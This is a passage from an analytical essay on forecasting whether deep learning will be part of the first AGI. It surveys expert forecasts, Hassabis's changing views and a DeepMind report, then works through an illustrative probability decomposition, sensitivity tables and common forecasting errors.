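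| First AGI | Metaculus: based on deep learning | AAAI: scaling current approaches | LessWrong: small variations | Forum estimate: LLMs scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM like today's, but larger and better trained | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LLM with a new way of learning after release | Yes | Arguable | Depends on how big the insight is | Arguable |
| Predictive world model that isn't an LLM | Yes | Probably not | Depends on how big the insight is | No |
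| Symbolic reasoner with a network only for vision | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Brain emulation from measured connections | No | No | No | No |

The forecasts differ most over new kinds of deep network, like those that LeCun and Sutton are trying to build. Someone who thinks such a network is the most likely first AGI should be pessimistic about scaling and still agree with the Metaculus median. The machine in the fourth row would contain deep learning without being based on it, so none of these forecasts measures the probability that deep learning will be part of the first AGI in the loosest sense.

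### How Hassabis changed his estimate

Hassabis has answered both questions more than once. In 2018 he told TechRepublic that deep learning was "definitely not enough to solve AI", according to Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won’t solve AI*. He regarded it as one component and thought AGI might need another six to twelve breakthroughs like it. DeepMind wanted its systems to progress from playing Go to what he called a symbolic level of reasoning in mathematics, language and logic, and to learn from much less data.

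By January 2026 his list was far shorter. He told Kantrowitz that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term planning. He said scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but when pressed he leaned towards thinking new ones would be needed. He expected AGI, by his own demanding definition, in five to ten years.

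His view that deep learning would be a component of AGI hardly changed over those eight years. In 2018 he considered it one part of the answer, and in 2026 he was sure that large foundation models would be the key component, if not the only one. In 2018 he was firm that deep learning alone would not be enough, but by 2026 he only leaned that way. Some items on his 2018 list were probably missing from the later one because researchers had dealt with them. LLMs, which are deep networks, have learned to handle language and much of mathematics.

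His 2026 statement is also riskier than the one from 2018, because foundation models are only one type of deep network. If a newly designed deep network that learned entirely from its own experience reached AGI first, Hassabis would be wrong about foundation models, but the broader claim about deep learning would still be right. He has an obvious interest in the matter because he heads a laboratory that sells access to such models, but he isn't committed to networks alone. He describes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, two of his laboratory's best-known systems, as hybrids, and he told Kantrowitz that AGI could be one too.

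### Google DeepMind on the limits of current methods

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) examines those limits in more detail. Fourteen researchers, most of them at Hassabis's company, wrote the report in June 2026 and have since revised it. It is mainly about how AI might develop beyond AGI, but it also covers what could stop AI from getting that far. Its bar for AGI is much lower than Hassabis's, requiring only the performance of a median person on most cognitive tasks.

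They report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm, in which LLMs have frozen weights but can use tools, is insufficient for AGI. This fits the AAAI result. They distinguish evolutions of the paradigm, such as continual learning and better memory, from paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures or training procedures. They think AGI will need some of the evolutions, but they do not conclude that neural networks will have to be replaced. Shifts are harder to predict, and would probably come only after the evolutions had stopped working.

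Their examples of possible paradigm shifts include spiking neurons, analogue computers, pretraining by reinforcement learning, and explicit world models. Most of these could still involve deep networks, so a paradigm shift need not mean the end of deep learning.

Genewein and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for thinking that current methods might go a long way. It relies on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent developed by Marcus Hutter, who is one of the 14. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate. Before it has any evidence, it gives each one a weight of roughly:

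2^(−L)

L is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the weight. As observations come in, AIXI raises the weight of environments in which they were likely and lowers the rest. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all the environments.

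No computer can run AIXI, because nobody can compute those program lengths in general. But prediction could in principle account for most of what AIXI does, and a network trained to predict an extremely wide range of data approximates that prediction in a limited way. Developers could then add search and planning, much as they already do in agents. If the approximation keeps improving with scale, there is no obvious theoretical reason for today's methods to stop short of AGI. Genewein and colleagues say this argument is neither complete nor conclusive, and note that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

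The argument supports the claim that deep learning is sufficient for AGI more than the claim that it is necessary, because it requires a very good general predictor but not a particular kind. A vastly better version of Chollet's search for short programs would approximate AIXI at least as naturally as a neural network does.

On the other side, they list problems that might rule out training on large collections of existing data. The data doesn't mark which facts nobody could know, so a model can learn to guess confidently. A model that learns to act by reading about other people's actions may draw the wrong lessons about the effects of its own. Each problem has eased in newer models, but one of them could still prove impossible to fix within the paradigm.

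Alexander Lerchner, another of the 14, raises the most ambitious objection, the "abstraction barrier". He suspects that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but not form new ones from raw experience. The report describes a hypothetical modern model trained on the same amount of text, but with scientific knowledge only from before Newton, and calls it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity.

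That seems right, but no person reasoned from pre-Newtonian texts to general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries, with telescopes and laboratories, and a fair test would give the model similar opportunities. The barrier also matters less for AGI than for more advanced AI, since the report suggests that it might keep a single AI at about human level. Deep networks can already use the proposed remedy, learning by interaction and reinforcement.

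The report gives no probability for any of this. One of several bottlenecks it lists is that large pretrained networks or gradient descent may be unable to lead to AGI, and it leaves open how important that bottleneck is.

### Who answered, and when

The people who answer these questions are rarely a representative sample. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is unusually open about how it chose its experts. For its report on barriers to AGI, it mostly interviewed experts who think that scaling LLMs will be enough, because it wanted to examine the near future. It warns readers not to treat the result as the full range of expert opinion. Anyone who treated those interviews as a survey would conclude almost the opposite of the AAAI finding.

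The AAAI sample may lean the other way. Most of its respondents work at universities, where they seldom have the hardware to train the largest models, and some have spent their careers on other methods. Company leaders have different incentives. Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei's remark that AGI "could come as early as 2026" alongside the survey, and noted that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers and energy. His remark is also nearly impossible to disprove, because "could" allows any later date.

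These interests should affect forecasts of whether deep learning will be enough more than forecasts of the component claim. A company that sells LLMs benefits if people believe that LLMs will be enough, and a university researcher with a rival method benefits if people believe they won't be. But Hassabis, LeCun and the many survey respondents who want to combine learning with reasoning all allow for deep learning in their plans. Although some of them built their reputations on deep networks, they disagree about so much else that their agreement on this point is better evidence than a 95% probability from self-selected forecasters.

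Age is a more serious problem for the forecasts about scaling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies effective computation by about 1.5 a year, larger investment by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. If that rate has held, effective computation has grown about a millionfold since the LessWrong poll. The AAAI survey is newer, but it still predates GPT-5 and the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. We can't assume that its respondents would give the same answer today, though they might, because continual learning, one of the weaknesses they worried about, is still a weakness.

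Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also bear on the chances of alternatives to deep learning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Among 205 experts, the median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. They put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

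The forum participant's 65% applies only if AGI arrives before 2035. The panel's forecasts put the chance of that below one in four, so the 65% doesn't cover the outcomes the panel considers more likely. The panel's definition of AGI is very demanding, and a less demanding one would bring the forecast dates forward, so the 65% would apply to more of them. Someone who accepts the median of 2050 should give new methods a higher chance than someone who expects AGI in 2030.

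The extra decades might help new methods more than they seem to. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. A method invented in 2030 could largely skip that stage, because the leading laboratories already have the computers. But the new method might still use deep learning, since the transformer, the essay's example of a new paradigm, was a new kind of deep network.

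## Working out a probability

Because the alternatives to deep learning have longer to catch up if AGI arrives late, a forecast is easier to make, and to criticise, when it treats early, middle and late arrival separately:

P(part) = P(early) · P(part | early) + P(middle) · P(part | middle) + P(late) · P(part | late)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(part | late) is the probability that deep learning is part of the first AGI if AGI arrives late. The three arrival probabilities add up to 1 because the calculation assumes that AGI arrives at some point. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI never arrives can multiply the result by 0.9 to get the probability that AGI arrives and deep learning is part of the first one.

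### A worked example

"Early" means that the first AGI arrives by the end of 2032, "middle" means 2033 to 2045, and "late" means after 2045. "Part" means that the finished system contains a deep network, and "core" means that an LLM provides most of its capabilities. All the inputs below are illustrative.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in this period | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
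| Deep learning is part, given the period | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| An LLM is the core, given the period | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

P(part) = 0.35 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.80 ≈ 0.91

P(LLM core) = 0.35 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.52

These inputs give a 48% chance that the first AGI will have something other than an LLM at its core. Even in that case, the chance that it will include deep learning is about four in five. The overall chance that the first AGI won't include deep learning is 9%, and 7 of those 9 percentage points come from scenarios in which AGI arrives late.

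### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed, except that the arrival probabilities have to change together because they must add up to 1.

| Input | Range | Probability that deep learning is part |
|---|---|---|
| Early value | 0.95 to 1.00 | 90% to 92% |
| Middle value | 0.85 to 0.98 | 88% to 92% |
| Late value | 0.60 to 0.95 | 84% to 96% |
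| Arrival | From 0.15, 0.25, 0.60 to 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 87% to 95% |

The late value matters most because reasonable people can disagree widely about it. The later set of arrival probabilities roughly matches the forecast of the expert panel whose median date for AGI was 2050.

Arrival dates matter much more to the forecast for LLMs, which ranges from 37% to 67% over the same two sets. Moving ten points of probability from late to early arrival raises the LLM forecast by 6.5 points, because its early and late values differ by 0.65, but raises the deep learning forecast by only 1.9 points. So two people can disagree strongly about when AGI will arrive and about the future of LLMs, but still give similar forecasts for deep learning.

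### Where the conditional values come from

A value such as 0.80 is hard to judge directly. It is easier to estimate how likely a late AGI is to contain no deep learning, because that requires three things: its core must not be an LLM, the core must not be based on deep learning at all, and the builders must not have added a deep network for some smaller job.

| Illustrative probability | Early | Middle | Late |
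|---|---|---|---|
| The core is not an LLM | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| If so, the system is not based on deep learning | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| If so, it contains no deep network at all | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The second row is low in the early period because the best-funded rivals to LLMs are nearly all deep networks too. It rises later as brain emulation and undiscovered methods become more plausible. The third row could be lower because a trained vision network is easy to add, but a brain emulation or a program designed by an LLM might not need one.

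Leaving out the third row gives the probability that the first AGI will be *based on* deep learning, which is about 87%. This is between the mean and the median of the Metaculus forecasts on that question.

Setting out the steps also helps people find where they disagree. The forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities, and says that correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one from nothing. A critic who thinks 91% is too high can say whether the problem is the dates, the prospects of LLMs or the chance of a rival without neural networks.

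### Alexander on new paradigms

Scott Alexander considered how much of today's systems a new idea would keep. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, he listed the landmarks on the way to modern LLMs:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a feedforward network with hidden layers
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and the LLM
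- 2022: chatbots trained on human feedback
- 2024: chain of thought and extra computation while answering

Alexander compares the list to an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots have a recent common ancestor, but they share only a distant one with other descendants of the multi-layer perceptron. So anyone who says AGI needs a new paradigm should say where on the tree AGI will branch off. In Alexander's account, LeCun thinks the first AGI may branch off before the transformer but keep deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else.

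Under the broad definition, an AGI could come from a line of research that split from today's deep learning as early as 1967 and still count as using deep learning, provided that it trained its hidden layers. An AGI without deep learning would have to come from an even earlier split or from an unrelated line of research.

Alexander also argues that needing a breakthrough doesn't imply a long delay. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for predicting how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. His companion post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, illustrates the rule with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another one soon is quite likely. When a years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of another within x years is:

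x / (a + x)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Deep learning was 16 years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an idea as important as deep learning within about five years.

Alexander's other reason is that laboratories have little incentive to gamble on a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects that they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and that progress would then resume from where LLMs had left off. This would raise the forecast for deep learning, because AGI would arrive sooner and because most of the proposals that laboratories could try immediately are deep networks. But he gives no strong reason to expect that one of those proposals would work within months.

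### Testing the argument

Lindy's law depends on the assumption that we know nothing else about how long something will last. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, criticised a version of the rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had presented as universal. Applied to a woman on her 50th birthday, it gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. The rule fails here because we already know how long people live.

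We know something about AI research too, including how many people work on it and how much they spend. Alexander recommends the rule only as a default when we are truly ignorant. He expects breakthroughs to come faster than it predicts because the number of researchers has grown quickly. The rule did badly in one case on his own list. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a 2% chance of another landmark within a year, and modern deep learning arrived in 2010.

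Another way of counting discoveries gives much later dates. In a review of older forecasts, Epoch AI describes a model that counts discoveries since 1945 at least as significant as the LSTM. The model assumes that such discoveries continue at a steady rate and estimates what fraction of the necessary ones researchers have already made. It gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2050 and 15% by 2100. Epoch's staff did not find it convincing and gave it 3% of the total weight among five models.

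The two methods differ mainly because Alexander estimates the wait for one breakthrough, while the older model estimates the wait for all the remaining ones. If AGI needs one more idea as important as the transformer, his argument for a short delay is reasonable. If it needs five, and one arrives every nine years, the last will come in about 2071.

The choice of landmarks is a more serious weakness. Alexander started from LLMs and worked backwards, so every item on his list is an ancestor of LLMs. Such a list would make each landmark seem to build on earlier ones even if AI research had often changed direction. His list leaves out the tree search that AlphaGo used, for example, because LLMs did not grow out of it. We therefore can't use the list to estimate how often important new ideas in AI build on neural networks.

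The next landmark could also be of another kind. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that his brain-like paradigm would need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. If so, it could overtake LLMs with little warning. One commenter replied that the core of modern LLMs would also fit into a 30-page guide, yet took many years to develop. The commenter also thought developers might mix the new paradigm with LLMs, in which case deep learning would still be part of the result. Another commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if LLMs fall short.

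To allow for these objections in the worked example, suppose the late chance that a rival to LLMs is not based on deep learning rises from 0.35 to 0.60, because Alexander's list is such weak evidence about the next landmark. The overall probability for deep learning then falls from 91% to 86%. If the middle chance also rises, from 0.15 to 0.40, it falls to 84%. Byrnes's paradigm alone justifies a smaller change, since it might count as deep learning.

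### Common errors

The most common error is probably to assume that if deep learning is not sufficient for AGI, it will not be part of the first one. People make this error when they lower their forecast for deep learning every time an LLM fails at something, or when they conclude that deep learning has a 24% chance because 76% of researchers in the survey doubted scaling. Someone certain that no LLM will be the core of the first AGI can put 1 in every column of the first row of the three-step table. With the other inputs unchanged, deep learning still has an 86% chance of being part of the first AGI, or 82% with the later arrival dates.

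Changing a definition midway is harder to notice. A forecaster might take early arrival dates from people who would call a good LLM agent an AGI, then choose the conditional probabilities using Hassabis's much higher standard. Epoch warns that its averages combine forecasts that define AGI differently. The meaning of "deep learning" can change too, for example if someone counts a brain-like algorithm as a rival when estimating its chances of success but as deep learning once it succeeds. Writing the definition next to each input usually exposes the problem.

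People also treat correlated opinions as independent. Suppose a forecaster starts at 80%, or odds of four to one, and hears three experts say that deep learning will be part of AGI. If each opinion independently doubles the odds, the odds rise to 32 to one, or 97%. If all three experts are reacting to the same success of LLMs, doubling the odds once is more appropriate and gives eight to one, or 89%. A forecaster makes this mistake by raising a forecast each time another person repeats a familiar reason.

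Epoch's review includes a clear example of this overlap. It lists a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation AGI needs. It also lists Cotra's later personal forecast, which she derived from the same model, and a forecast by Holden Karnofsky that draws on several of the listed models. Someone who treated these three as independent would count some of the evidence more than once.

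### What should change the estimate

In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute studied how much single events should change a long-range forecast. It interviewed experts and skilled forecasters, used the interviews to write 75 questions, and asked eight forecasters how the answer to each would change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It scored each question by how much its answer was expected to change the forecast, so a question about a dramatic but very unlikely event scored low.

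In a comparison with popular questions from forecasting platforms, the best question scored only about 6% of the maximum. A popular question about brain emulation scored 0.23%. The sample was tiny and the forecast was about extinction, but the method applies equally well to deep learning.

The table below starts from the 91% in the worked example. The sizes of the changes are again illustrative.

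| Observation | Changed inputs | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| A leading LLM improves at a job for months by updating its weights | Arrival: 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 94% |
| Another kind of deep network overtakes LLMs on many kinds of task | None | 91% |
| An emulated mouse brain, built from measured connections, learns as a real one does | Late value: 0.70 | 88% |
| LLM progress stalls for several years and nothing replaces it | Arrival: 0.15, 0.25, 0.60 | 87% |
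| An LLM turns its general skills into a program without neural networks and loses little | Middle: 0.88; late: 0.60 | 82% |
| A system without neural networks learns from raw text to follow unfamiliar instructions | Middle: 0.80; late: 0.55 | 78% |

If another kind of deep network overtook LLMs, the forecast for an LLM core would fall, perhaps from 52% to 27%, without lowering the forecast for deep learning. Evidence that a system can be general without a neural network would lower the deep learning forecast most, but no one has yet produced any.

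These changes shouldn't simply be added together, because one event can make another more likely. A long stall in LLM progress, for instance, would probably send more money to systems without neural networks.

A forecaster should also update when a possible event doesn't happen. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system in the last row will appear by the end of 2028, and that seeing it would lower the estimate to 78%. If 2028 ends without it, the estimate should rise by less than one percentage point, because the average of the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, should equal the present estimate. Another benchmark record for an LLM should also change the estimate very little, since anyone who gives LLMs an 85% chance of being the core of an early AGI already expects many more records.
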